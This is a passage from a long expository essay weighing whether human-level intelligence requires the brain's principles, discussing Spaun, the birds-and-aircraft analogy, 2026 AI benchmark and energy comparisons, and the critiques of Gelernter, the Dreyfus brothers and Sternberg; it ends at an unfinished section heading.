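Here eᵢ is either 1 or −1, and sets whether the neuron fires more for high values of x or for low ones. The gain αᵢ is its sensitivity, bᵢ is a constant background current, and the curve Gᵢ gives the firing rate for each level of input current. The gains and background currents vary at random, so each neuron responds a little differently. Anyone who knows the firing rates can then estimate x with a weighted sum:

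x̂ = Σ dᵢaᵢ

The modellers choose the decoding weights, dᵢ, that make the estimate x̂ as close as possible to x over the whole range.

For example, suppose two neurons represent a value x, one firing at 50 + 50x spikes per second and the other at 50 − 50x, with decoding weights of 0.01 and −0.01. If x is 0.4, they fire at 70 and 30, and the estimate of x is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If noise raises the second rate to 33, the estimate falls to 0.37. With hundreds of neurons, such errors partly cancel, so the group's estimate can be much more precise than any single neuron's.

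To pass x to a second group, the modellers multiply each decoding weight dᵢ by the receiving neuron's gain αⱼ and preferred direction eⱼ. The product, αⱼeⱼdᵢ, is the strength of an ordinary synapse from neuron i to neuron j. With other decoding weights, the second group receives a function of x, such as its square, as long as the neurons' response curves are varied enough. The modellers can therefore calculate the synapses for a chosen computation directly. Eliasmith notes that a biologically plausible rule could learn them instead, but the modellers used the quicker direct calculation for most of Spaun.

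### How semantic pointers bind symbols

Spaun uses semantic pointers to represent ideas such as "the second digit was a seven", which a single number cannot represent. Semantic pointers are long lists of numbers, each held by a population of neurons in the way just described, that compress something more detailed. The visual part of the model reduces a 784-pixel image to a much shorter list that keeps its main features. Another stage turns that list into the pointer for a concept, such as TWO.

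Remembering which digit came where requires attaching each digit to a position. Simply adding the pointers for TWO, SEVEN, FIRST and SECOND would not work, because the total would be the same for 2 7 as for 7 2. So Spaun combines each digit with its position using an operation called circular convolution, written ⊗:

(a ⊗ b)ₖ = Σⱼ aⱼbₖ₋ⱼ

The subscripts wrap around, so the position before the first is the last. When b is all zeros except for a single 1, the operation rotates a by some number of places, so a reader can follow an example by hand.

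Let TWO be (1, 1, 1, −1) and SEVEN be (1, −1, 1, 1). FIRST rotates a list one place to the right, and SECOND rotates it two places. To store the sequence 2 7, the network applies FIRST to TWO, giving (−1, 1, 1, 1), and SECOND to SEVEN, giving (1, 1, 1, −1). It then adds the two results to get the memory (0, 2, 2, 0).

To recall the first digit, it rotates the memory back one place, to (2, 2, 0, 0). It then compares the result with each known digit by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The score is 4 for TWO and 0 for SEVEN, so the answer is 2. Rotating the memory back two places gives (2, 0, 0, 2), which scores 0 for TWO and 4 for SEVEN.

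Four numbers are too few for a real memory. In the example, SEVEN in second place has the same four numbers as TWO on its own, and a longer list would soon produce wrong answers. With hundreds of numbers and more varied position pointers, such coincidences become very unlikely, but each item still adds some noise to the recall of the others. Because the pointer stays the same length however many items it holds, a fixed set of neurons can store structured information that nobody wired it to store in advance. Critics had long considered neural networks weak at this.

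### How well Spaun did

Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen before. Eliasmith gives about 98% for people, from a study that used a different collection of digits. The pattern task resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test. On the 5 of its 36 puzzles that need only the kind of rule Spaun can infer, people average 89%, and guessing would give 13%. Spaun's adjusted score on its own version was 88%. This does not make Spaun as intelligent as the people who took the test, because the comparison covers only those five puzzles and Spaun's version uses digits instead of unfamiliar shapes.

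Spaun's mistakes are perhaps better evidence. Like people, it recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. The team created 40 versions of the model with different random neurons and compared their recall with 22 published human averages. Of these, 17 fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. Its response speed depends on four settings. The team took these from measurements of how quickly brain chemicals act and did not adjust them to fit the behaviour.

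Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith's *Spaun* describes a version of the model with 2.3 million neurons that performed six tasks. The version that performs eight tasks is only about 9% larger, which fits the claim that the tasks share most of their machinery.

But Spaun cannot learn an entirely new task. Its synapses change only while it is learning which choice brings the most reward. It cannot move its eye or shift its attention, and it has hardly any concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9. It lacks many brain areas, and those it has contain too few neurons and perform only some of their functions. Eliasmith also says that Spaun offers little insight into how such a system could develop from birth. That matters for human-level intelligence because the designers had to supply much of the organisation that a child's brain develops for itself. Spaun is good evidence that spiking neurons can manipulate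 symbols, but much weaker evidence that its principles would produce general intelligence in a larger model.

Eliasmith later presented a second version. In a talk transcribed as *How to build a brain* (diyhpl.us, 2023), he says he believes it is the largest functional brain model in the world.

### Birds and aircraft

The rival view is that engineers should find out what intelligence requires and build it by whatever means work. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford compare the pursuit of artificial intelligence with the history of flight. In their account, early inventors gave their machines flapping wings and even beaks, which was reasonable while nobody knew which parts of a bird mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers divided flight into separate problems, such as lift, power and stability, and solved each in turn. People could recognise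 the airfoil, the wing shape that provides lift, in a gull's wing only after engineers had discovered it by experimenting with artificial flyers.

In their 2023 paper, Zador and colleagues reply that pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that the comparison gets the goal wrong because aeronautical engineers do not aim for "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers aim for human-level intelligence. Anyone who wanted an aircraft to fly through dense forest and land on a branch would be wise to study how birds do it. Hayes and Ford had already doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch, but concluded that engineers should give up imitation as a goal and build machines that complement people.

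So the two sides largely agree about aircraft but disagree about what AI is for. The reply has some force here, because human-level intelligence means the full range of what people do. But it shows only that copying would be sensible, not that it is necessary. Engineers can also keep learning from birds long after they have learned to fly without copying them. *Birdlike robot flies steady without a vertical tail* (Sieben, 2025) describes PigeonBot II, a robot that stays stable by moving its wings and tail as a pigeon does. Most aeroplanes need a vertical tail for stability, which adds weight and drag.

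Banerjee (2025) points out another difficulty in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, which is that flight obeys physical laws that engineers understand well, while intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and context. Engineers can calculate lift, but nobody has an equivalent formula for intelligence. This makes it harder to tell which features of the brain are essential to intelligence and which are incidental.

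### Goertzel's bet

The same disagreement appears in forecasts of how human-level AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would come first from emulating the brain. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted this as one plausible future but described another, in which AI systems unlike people reach human-level intelligence first by acting in virtual worlds.

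In a talk the same year, Goertzel (2007) said he thought neuroscientists knew too little about higher thought to guide engineers, and that the route through the brain would take until about 2040. With enough funding, he said, computer science could quite possibly produce a powerful general intelligence by 2020, or within five years if everything went well for Novamente, his own project. His route did not require anyone to map a brain first, but he admitted that it was riskier. A machine that reproduced what the brain does would obviously work, he thought, whereas human designers might not be clever enough to invent an alternative.

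His dates were too early, and Novamente did not produce a general intelligence. But he was right that machines unlike the brain would advance much faster than brain models, though he did not foresee what kind of machines they would be. Today's leading systems are large neural networks trained on enormous collections of text, images and other data, so they owe more to McCulloch and Pitts than his forecast suggested.

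### What conventional AI can do in late 2026

These systems are mostly transformers, networks built around attention. They have no spikes, dopamine or cortical columns, and they multiply huge tables of numbers at every step. Their results are now the best test of whether intelligence needs the brain's more specific principles.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

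Longer tasks show the same trend. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best figure was about one hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

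Mathematics provides the clearest cases, because a proof is either right or wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. GeekRadar reported in December that another OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, in six papers dated 4 December. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades. Original mathematics of the highest standard therefore does not require spiking neurons or a human childhood.

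The same models can still fail at things most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 of them on 544 easy questions. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to answer a question correctly every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped the models far less with pictures than with text.

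This fits the NeuroAI claim that machines have most to learn from animals about perception. But Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on weaknesses and cannot show how common they are in ordinary use. A present failure also doesn't show that only a brain-like design could fix it. In January 2025, someone could have argued from the 8% score on Humanity's Last Exam that expert knowledge needed brain-like machinery, and would have been shown wrong in less than two years.

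Whether intelligence needs the brain's principles also depends on how broadly one defines a principle. Nearly all the systems described here rely on one principle taken from the brain, networks of simple units with adjustable connections, so their success can't show that it is unnecessary. The systems also demonstrate that a great deal of expert reasoning doesn't need more specific principles, such as spikes, neuromodulators and replay during sleep. Current evidence doesn't settle whether those principles are necessary for skilled handling of unfamiliar objects or for learning throughout a lifetime.

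### Energy and data

The brain's advantage is much clearer in energy use. In 2026, Zador and colleagues put the electricity needed to train a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. Their 2023 figure for GPT-3, an earlier language model, was just over 1 gigawatt-hour. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours from birth to age 20, so 50 gigawatt-hours could run about 14,000 brains for that long.

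That comparison is biased against the machine in one respect, because a company trains a model once and can then run many copies, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If ten million people used the model, training would take 5 kilowatt-hours per user, about what a brain uses in ten days. Answering their questions would use additional electricity. It is also unclear how much of the brain's history to count. Leo Kozachkov, a neuroscientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, asks whether such comparisons are "apples to oranges", because the brain evolved for hundreds of millions of years before any individual began to learn.

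Physical differences help explain at least part of the gap. A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. In the brain, synapses both store information and take part in the computation. Most neurons are also silent at any moment, and a typical cell in the cortex may fire less than once a second. Neuromorphic chips imitate this arrangement and compute only when a spike arrives.

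These chips are still far less energy-efficient than the brain. In *BrainFuse*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran about 38,000 detailed model neurons with 100 million synapses on one such chip, using as little as 1.98 watts. That is roughly 50 million synapses per watt. The brain runs about 100 trillion synapses on about 20 watts, or 5 trillion per watt, which is 100,000 times as many.

The difference in data is just as large. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to its technical report (2025). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 270,000 times as many words as the child hears.

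Some of that text provides knowledge no child has, such as the contents of law books in dozens of languages. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and inherit a brain that evolution has already organised. Even so, a child can learn to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, so brains probably use some learning methods that current AI lacks. Such methods would make AI cheaper and let it work where data are scarce. They would be necessary for human-level intelligence only if, without them, some ability required more data or energy than anyone could supply.

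### Brain-like and conventional designs on the same task

Most comparisons between brains and AI involve different tasks, amounts of training and budgets. Chen and colleagues kept more of these the same by training networks of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and conventional networks under identical conditions, on tasks that included classifying images and recorded speech. The Hodgkin–Huxley networks matched or beat the integrate-and-fire ones, and their advantage was clearest when the researchers added noise to the inputs. In the faster version of the software, the networks with the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley neurons took an estimated 1.31 times as long to train.

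They attribute the advantage to the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron's internal currents, which help determine when it fires and so limit the influence of a disturbed input. When they increased the membrane's capacitance, which weakens that effect, the networks became more accurate on clean inputs and less accurate on noisy ones. So biological detail can help a spiking network cope with noise. This doesn't establish an advantage over conventional AI, and the tasks were small and far from what language models do.

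Monty provides a more direct contrast. Leadholm and colleagues found that it compared well with deep-learning systems in how quickly it learned household objects, how well it kept learning new ones, and how much computation it needed. NeuroAI researchers would expect these strengths. But Monty's designers built in the assumption that the world consists of three-dimensional objects with features at particular places, which suited the task.

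Quanta Magazine also reports that conventional networks can share features with the brain. A team led by the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy found in 2024 that these networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The same year, Ev Fedorenko and her colleagues at MIT found that different neural networks develop activity resembling one another's and the brain's, although nobody designed them to. If training alone can produce some of the brain's solutions, engineers may not need to copy them.

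### Whether the brain's principles would be enough

None of this shows how far a machine built on the brain's principles could go. An aeroplane proves that flight does not require flapping, but it is not evidence that a flapping machine could not fly. Similarly, a transformer that proves theorems shows that a machine can do so without following the brain's principles, but not whether a larger and better Spaun would eventually prove them too.

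People are intelligent, so the brain's full set of working principles must be enough to produce intelligence when they operate together in a brain that has grown and learned normally. Nobody knows whether the principles found so far include all the ones that matter, or how to arrange them. Spaun has spikes, a system for choosing actions and a way to bind symbols, but it cannot learn a task beyond its original eight. It might lack a mechanism nobody has discovered, a known one that its designers left out, or simply enough neurons and experience.

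The modest record of brain-like machines is only weak evidence against them, because their small scale may explain it. No one has given a brain-like design resources comparable to those behind a leading language model. A human brain has about 34,000 times as many neurons as Spaun. Zador and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, nearly all of it on transformers.

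Researchers could at least measure whether a machine works the way the brain does. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model should match people's behaviour and that its internal activity should be as similar to a brain's as one individual's brain activity is to another's. Even if a model passed, researchers would not know which of the shared features made it intelligent. To find out, they would have to remove the features one at a time, train each version on the same data, and see which abilities disappeared.

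## The case that analytical power is only part of human intelligence

Researchers usually test thinking machines with problems that people solve by concentrating, such as number patterns for Spaun, or exam questions and theorems for language models. Several sceptics object that these problems test only part of human intelligence. People also notice when one situation feels like another, and know what to say to a grieving friend without working it out. If these abilities differ in kind from analysis, a machine could keep getting better at proving theorems without ever acquiring them.

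### Gelernter's cognitive spectrum

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Lost in the Woods* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), David Gelernter of Yale University starts from the common observation that as people tire, they concentrate less well and think differently. He arranges every kind of thought along a "cognitive spectrum" according to how focused the thinker is.

Analytical thought is at the top of the spectrum. Someone following a proof has to keep the premises, the goal and the intermediate steps in mind, and controls which thought comes next. Common sense is a little lower and depends more on remembering what worked before than on first principles. Lower still, a person gazing out of a window drifts from one memory to another but can go back to work at will. On the edge of sleep this free association goes unchecked, and dreaming is at the bottom.

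Remembering also changes as focus falls. Gelernter (2010), in *Dream-Logic, the Internet and Artificial Thought*, gives the example of a memory of last summer's beach. An alert person inspects the memory from outside, while a drowsy one may hear the waves and feel the sand again. In a dream, the remembered scene replaces the real surroundings. He suggests thinking of focus as a bodily quantity, like heart rate, that rises and falls several times a day.

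Gelernter thinks AI researchers mistook the top of this spectrum for the whole. AI programs of the 1950s proved theorems in logic and geometry, and at their best they seemed to be thinking. First Things' *Supple Mind*, Nicholas Carr's review of Gelernter's book *The Tides of Mind*, gives two reasons for the mistake. Scientists built computers to do jobs they had done with their own minds, so when the machines succeeded, it was natural to conclude that minds resembled computers. Modern culture also has what Gelernter calls a "civilized bias" towards practical reasoning, and dismisses other kinds of thought as daydreaming.

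He calls the spectrum a "prescientific theory", not established science. He compares it to the idea that the earth is round, which does not explain the tides or the seasons but which anyone trying to explain them needs to know. His evidence is mostly introspection and literature, and Carr would have liked him to test his ideas more against research on the nervous system.

Most people would agree that drowsiness changes thought, but it is much less clear that a single quantity explains all the differences, since people can daydream when wide awake and do their accounts when exhausted. Gelernter answers that focus determines what a mind tends to do, and that people can resist this tendency with effort.

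### How shared feelings could produce analogies

The spectrum matters most to Gelernter because he thinks it explains creativity. He believes creativity depends on discovering new analogies, and nobody knows how people discover them. Shakespeare, for example, compared someone he loved to a summer's day, although a person and a day look nothing alike and no chain of reasoning leads from one to the other.

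Gelernter's explanation is that emotions act as bar codes for memories. Two very different memories can evoke the same emotion in a person, and when focus is low, one can then call up the other. The poet could compare the beloved to a summer's day because both made him feel the same way. Gelernter calls this process "affect linking", according to Times Higher Education's *The great conjuring trick of all time* (1995), a review of his book *The Muse in the Machine*.

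For emotions to give rise to analogies, they have to be far more varied than the words for them. Gelernter mentions the feeling of opening a mailbox that probably holds good news but might hold a crushing disappointment. There is no word for this feeling, yet it could connect two experiences that have nothing else in common. Because the feelings are personal, one person may see an analogy that nobody else has seen.

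In First Things' *Frequencies of Thought*, Gelernter adds that a mood can govern a whole train of thought, as when a frightened person on a dark street hears every noise as a threat. Gelernter also imagines a program with a "focus" knob. Turning the knob down would make the program reason less and associate more, and somewhere below the halfway point would be a zone in which it discovered new analogies.

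He gives no formula for the knob, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose the program picks its next memory by calculating

score = f × (similarity of subject) + (1 − f) × (similarity of emotion)

where f is the level of focus and every quantity lies between 0 and 1. The current thought is a fine summer's day. A weather forecast scores 0.9 for subject and 0.1 for emotion, while the memory of a loved one scores 0.1 and 0.9. With f at 0.9, the forecast wins by 0.82 to 0.18. With f at 0.2, the loved one wins by 0.74 to 0.26.

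The difficulty is obtaining the emotion scores, which the program would need for every memory. Gelernter admits that simulating emotions and representing memories in all their detail will both be hard. But once the program has the scores, using them to find analogies is ordinary computation.

Paul Hodgson, the musician and researcher who wrote the Times Higher Education review, doubts that creativity belongs at the low-focus end of Gelernter's spectrum. Mathematicians and chess players have creative insights while concentrating as hard as people ever do. Children, whom Gelernter places low on the spectrum, can also reason sharply. Hodgson also objects that people do not have an experience first and then attach an emotion to it, as the function E seems to suggest they do.

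Affect linking is at most one route to new ideas, because the AI systems that settled major mathematical problems in 2026 found original arguments even though nobody had built simulated emotions into them. Gelernter could argue that solutions often come when a problem lingers at the back of the mind, even in mathematics, and that may well be true of people.

### An intelligence that feels nothing

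Gelernter, a well-known opponent of the idea that software could be conscious, considers it hugely unlikely, though not impossible. But he writes in MIT Technology Review that an unconscious simulated intelligence "certainly could be built out of software". It would need only simulated emotions, not real ones.

In his 2010 essay, Gelernter describes how to build what philosophers call a zombie, a machine that converses and solves problems as a person would but experiences nothing. Programmers would write software models of consciousness and memory, and vary the balance between them as focus rises and falls. They would also need to model the body, since he thinks emotions come from brain and body together. Gelernter expects that engineers will one day overcome all the technical problems.

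He writes that no computer will be creative unless it can simulate all the nuances of human emotion, a condition he expects engineers to meet. Carr also quotes him as saying "Feelings are not computable". The two statements are compatible, despite the apparent contradiction, if the second is about the experience of a feeling and the first is about its effect on what a person thinks of next.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of *Daedalus*, the philosopher Robert Sokolowski distinguished between artificial flowers, which only look like flowers, and artificial light, which really does illuminate. Gelernter thinks artificial consciousness would be like the flowers. The problem-solving of Gelernter's zombie would be more like the light, because its solutions would work. He therefore objects that AI has left out most of thought, and he wants researchers to put it in.

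### Skill without rules

Gelernter takes many of his examples from poets and people falling asleep. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, both at the University of California, Berkeley, studied people at their most alert and capable, and they too concluded that reasoning plays a smaller part than it seems to. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) drew on flying manuals, interviews with pilots, and published studies of chess players and a jazz pianist. They argued that learners begin with abstract rules and come to rely on concrete cases, the reverse of the accepted view.

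In their model, learners pass through five stages, from novice to master, as four mental functions change in a fixed order. They first come to recognise things that only experience can teach. Later they see whole situations instead of separate features, and then they know what to do without analysing it. Finally they stop monitoring their own performance and become absorbed in it.

Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add a stage near the beginning. Their examples from driving show the progression:

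- A novice follows rules that require no experience, such as a formula for the safe distance at a given speed.
- An advanced beginner also recognises signs that are hard to define, such as the tilt of a driver's head while texting, and learns maxims about them.
- A competent driver chooses a goal, such as arriving quickly, which makes some things relevant and others not.
- A proficient driver senses at once that the car is entering a bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off.
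- An expert's foot lifts off the accelerator without any decision.
- A sixth stage, mastery, is open to highly motivated performers.

Rousse and Dreyfus point out that a chess grandmaster can play at five to ten seconds a move, and sometimes faster, without playing noticeably worse. That leaves little time to compare alternatives. Pilots told the Dreyfus brothers in 1980 that with experience they stopped feeling that they were flying an aeroplane and felt that they were flying. If they began to reflect on what they were doing, they flew worse.

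The brothers also used an experiment with a logic puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or A alone. In 1972, researchers gave 24 people a version with the same logical form about sealed envelopes and postage stamps. Of the 24, 22 solved it, but only seven solved a version with arbitrary symbols.

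If people reasoned by applying formal rules to whatever information they had, the two versions should have been about equally hard. The result is good evidence that familiarity matters, but people might still be unconsciously following rules they learned for familiar situations. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that no argument rules this out in principle, though they see no experimental evidence for it. Experts act quickly and often cannot explain what they do, but this shows only that they are not following rules consciously.

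Tests of intelligence might miss this kind of skill because an artificial task may prompt people to reason explicitly even if they seldom do so at work. In another of their examples, judges who were asked to set bail and pass sentence in a laboratory followed the published guidelines. In their own courtrooms, when they did not know that researchers were watching, the same judges relied heavily on the recommendations of lawyers and probation officers.

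Emotion also matters in learning, according to Rousse and Dreyfus, because learners move beyond competence only if they take their successes and failures to heart. Joy at a good result makes the approach behind it more likely to come to mind next time, and disappointment makes a bad approach less likely to. Spaun has a very simple version of this process. Its synapses change when a choice brings a reward, which affects its later choices in a similar way, though it feels no joy.

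### Making a mind and modelling the brain

The Dreyfus brothers' best-known target was a particular approach to AI. Their 1988 Daedalus essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, describes two research programmes that began in the 1950s.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led the attempt to make a mind. In their programs, symbols stood for features of the world and rules represented the relations between those features. They proposed that a large enough system of this kind could have general intelligence, and that anything with general intelligence would be such a system.

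Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, wanted to model the brain instead. He thought intelligent behaviour would be very hard to specify in advance, so researchers should build a network that could learn it. By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still pursued his approach, partly because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in a 1969 book that the simplest perceptrons had serious limitations.

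The brothers argue that symbolic AI failed to capture common sense. Its researchers built programs for tiny artificial worlds, such as a tabletop of toy blocks, and hoped to enlarge and combine them. But everyday situations make sense only against a background of shared human purposes and habits, which a world of blocks does not contain. The brothers suspect that much of this background cannot be written down because it is know-how. A child learns how water and sand behave by playing with them for years, and there may be no theory of everyday physics for a programmer to find.

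Papert had earlier dismissed Hubert's criticisms of AI with contempt. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay that appears on The Daily Papert, he accused Hubert of believing that no algorithm existed because he could not imagine one. That is a fair warning against claiming that computers will never do something. But the brothers' view of hand-written rules has held up well. Programs now handle everyday language because they learned from enormous numbers of examples, without anyone having to write out common sense as a list of facts.

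A simulated brain also runs on rules, but the same objection may not apply to it, because its rules describe neurons, not the task. The equation for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has no term for a driver's posture or the smell of burning oil. If its synapses could change, a network of such neurons might acquire a cook's judgement from experience without anyone writing a rule about cooking.

Turing had made a similar distinction in 1950 between rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, and the laws of nature that govern a person's body. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey the laws of nature. The Dreyfus brothers accept the point about networks. They write that the symbolic approach wrongly assumes that every area of life has a theory, while neural network modelling is not committed to this or any other philosophical assumption.

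Another worry about networks is how one could come to generalise as people do. Suppose a test asks for the next number after 1, 2, 4. Doubling gives 8, while adding 1, then 2, then 3 gives 7. Both rules fit the data, and a network that chose the unexpected one would not have made a logical mistake. Most people share a sense of which answers are reasonable, and in ordinary life that sense depends on the context. A designer can build a network that finds only the answers the designer considers reasonable, but then much of the intelligence is the designer's.

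The brothers suggest that a network may need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to share people's sense of what is reasonable. This is discouraging for an engineer designing a network from scratch, but it is close to an endorsement of copying a brain, since a good copy would have the brain's size and architecture, along with the connections that experience had formed from the initial ones. The brothers do not draw that conclusion. They think that such a network may be too hard to build, and that it would also need human desires and a humanlike body.

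### Sternberg's three abilities

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist who was also at Yale, divided intelligence differently in his 1985 book *Beyond IQ*. People use analytical ability to compare, evaluate and solve well-defined problems, and ordinary intelligence tests mostly measure this ability. They use creative ability to deal with new situations and produce new ideas, and practical ability to adapt to their surroundings, change them, or leave for better ones.

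Sternberg illustrated the theory with three graduate students he called Alice, Barbara and Celia. Alice had excellent test scores and was good at criticising other people's ideas, but had few of her own. Barbara had poor scores but very good ideas. Celia did not stand out in either respect, but could work out what a situation required and act on it. Much of what someone like Celia knows is what Sternberg calls tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up without being taught, such as how to win over a difficult colleague.

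Sternberg's account overlaps with the other two. Practical ability resembles the know-how that the Dreyfus brothers describe, and creative ability covers the discovery of analogies that Gelernter wants to explain. But Sternberg says a person can have analytical, creative and practical abilities in any combination, whereas Gelernter puts reasoning and creativity at different points on one spectrum. Psychologists dispute how separate Sternberg's three abilities are.

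Sternberg held that analytical, creative and practical abilities all rely on the same basic processes, such as planning a solution, carrying it out and learning new information. The abilities differ in the problems to which people apply those processes. His theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a machine could have only one of the three. If he is right, an artificial brain that had the processes in full would need no separate machinery for creativity or practical sense, though it might lack the experience to use the processes well.

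### The argument in steps

Gelernter, the Dreyfus brothers and Sternberg have different theories, but together they support one argument against artificial brains:

1. Human-level intelligence covers the full range of human mental tasks.
2. That range includes creative analogy, common sense and practical skill as well as analysis.
3. A machine can be good at analysis without having these other abilities.
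4. Existing artificial brains have only analytical ability.
5. Therefore existing artificial brains fall short of human-level intelligence, and becoming better at analysis will not be enough for them to reach it.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. A pocket calculator is a trivial example of step 3. Newell and Simon's programs are a better one, since they could prove theorems in logic but had no common sense.

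Step 4 is wrong as it stands. Spaun recognises handwriting, moves a simulated arm and learns by trial and error which choice brings the most reward, and none of this is explicit reasoning. Its analytical ability is rather small. A faithful copy of a fruit fly's brain would fit step 4 even less well, since it should be able to control flight but would not do algebra. The step describes the symbolic programs of the 1950s to the 1980s much better than models of brains.

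The sceptics can repair their argument by claiming only that every existing artificial brain has a small part of the human range. This claim is true, and the first half of the conclusion still follows from it. Papert's essay in Daedalus gives a reason not to expect the rest of the range to come easily. He warns that a mechanism common to all thinking would not explain how one kind of thinking differs from another, just as knowing how life began would not tell a biologist what a tiger looks like. Spaun uses the same neurons for all eight of its tasks, but that is little reason to think that more neurons of the same kind would produce jokes.

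Some sceptics draw a second and much stronger conclusion, that any simulation of neurons must have the same limits. Nothing in the first five steps supports this. They concern only what modellers have built so far. The stronger conclusion needs another premise:

6. At least some of the remaining abilities do not depend on neural activity that a computer can reproduce.
7. Therefore no simulation of neurons alone could have human-level intelligence.

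Step 6 could be true in two ways. The neural activity behind creativity or common sense might be impossible to compute, as Penrose believes, or these abilities might depend on something besides neurons. The sceptics' evidence that analysis is only part of intelligence does not establish either. For example, a person's sense of humour may be quite unlike algebra and still be produced entirely by neurons.

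Gelernter does not accept step 6 in its first form, because he thinks software could do everything that low-focus thought does. The Dreyfus brothers say that a sufficiently brainlike network may be too hard to build, which is a claim about engineering. Sternberg's theory classifies abilities and does not address which physical systems could have them.

### What a copied brain would include

Advocates of emulation answer the complaint that AI has neglected emotion by arguing that copying a whole brain does not require anyone to choose which abilities to include. A designer who builds a machine one ability at a time may leave one out because nobody thought of it or knew how to make it. A copied brain would include the amygdala, a small structure involved in fear and other emotions, as well as the hippocampus and the connections that let one memory call up another. If these circuits produce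 the analogies in a person's low-focus thought, an accurate copy should find analogies too, even if nobody ever learns how the circuits do it.

Part of what Gelernter calls focus may depend on certain brainstem cells that release noradrenaline, a neuromodulator associated with alertness. These cells fire steadily while a person is awake, slow down during drowsiness, and almost stop firing in the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams. An emulation that reproduced this system and its effects might move through something like the cognitive spectrum every day.

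The same reply applies to skill. In their 1980 report, the Dreyfus brothers suggested that experience leaves organised states in the brain that later let a person recognise similar situations. A copy of an expert's brain that captured those states would have the same expertise, without anyone having to turn it into rules.

But the reply works only if the copy includes the relevant parts. A minimal brain emulation, for example, need not include neuromodulation, and without it would have no obvious way to move between alertness and drowsiness. The sceptics' account of intelligence is therefore a good reason to require an emulation to include more than spikes and a wiring diagram.

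The sceptics' best answer, from Gelernter, is about chemistry. He is responding to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argues that neurons and yeast cells are fundamentally the same sort of thing, with different tasks to perform. If a mind comes from giving unconscious parts the right tasks, software parts should do as well as cells. In MIT Technology Review, Gelernter replies that neurons perform differently because they are chemically different. Large numbers of water molecules make something wet, but krypton atoms do not, whatever tasks they are given.

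Gelernter is arguing about consciousness here, much as Searle did, but his point about chemistry also suggests a more practical objection about what a copy could do. Modellers have to leave out most of the brain's chemistry, and they will naturally check their choices with tasks that are easy to score, many of which are analytical. If mood depends on slow chemical changes, including hormones from the rest of the body, a copy that omits them would have the circuits for emotion without the chemicals that normally drive them. It might solve every logic problem correctly and still never make an unexpected connection or have any preference about what happens to it.

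This is a serious objection to trusting an emulation solely because it reasons well. It does not establish step 6, because a computer can simulate both spikes and chemistry. If a copy had no moods, modellers could add the missing hormones and test it again, although each addition would require more measurement and computation. To rule out every neural simulation this way, a sceptic would have to identify an ability that stayed missing no matter how much brain chemistry the modellers included.

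The Dreyfus brothers come closest to such a claim at the end of their 1988 essay, where they consider whether the smallest unit that can be intelligent is a whole organism living in a human culture. If so, even a perfect model of the neurons would be incomplete. But an adult brain's synapses already carry the effects of decades in a body and a culture. Their suggestion would count against a copy of that brain only if intelligence also required a body and a society in the present.

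## The case that building an artificial brain is the first experiment

Argument alone cannot settle some questions about artificial brains, such as how much of a neuron's chemistry a copy can leave out, or whether a network with the brain's size and connections would acquire common sense. Some researchers conclude that someone will have to build an artificial brain and see what it does. They do not want to wait for a finished theory of intelligence, because they expect the artificial brain to help them find one.

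### Feynman's remark and Braitenberg's rule

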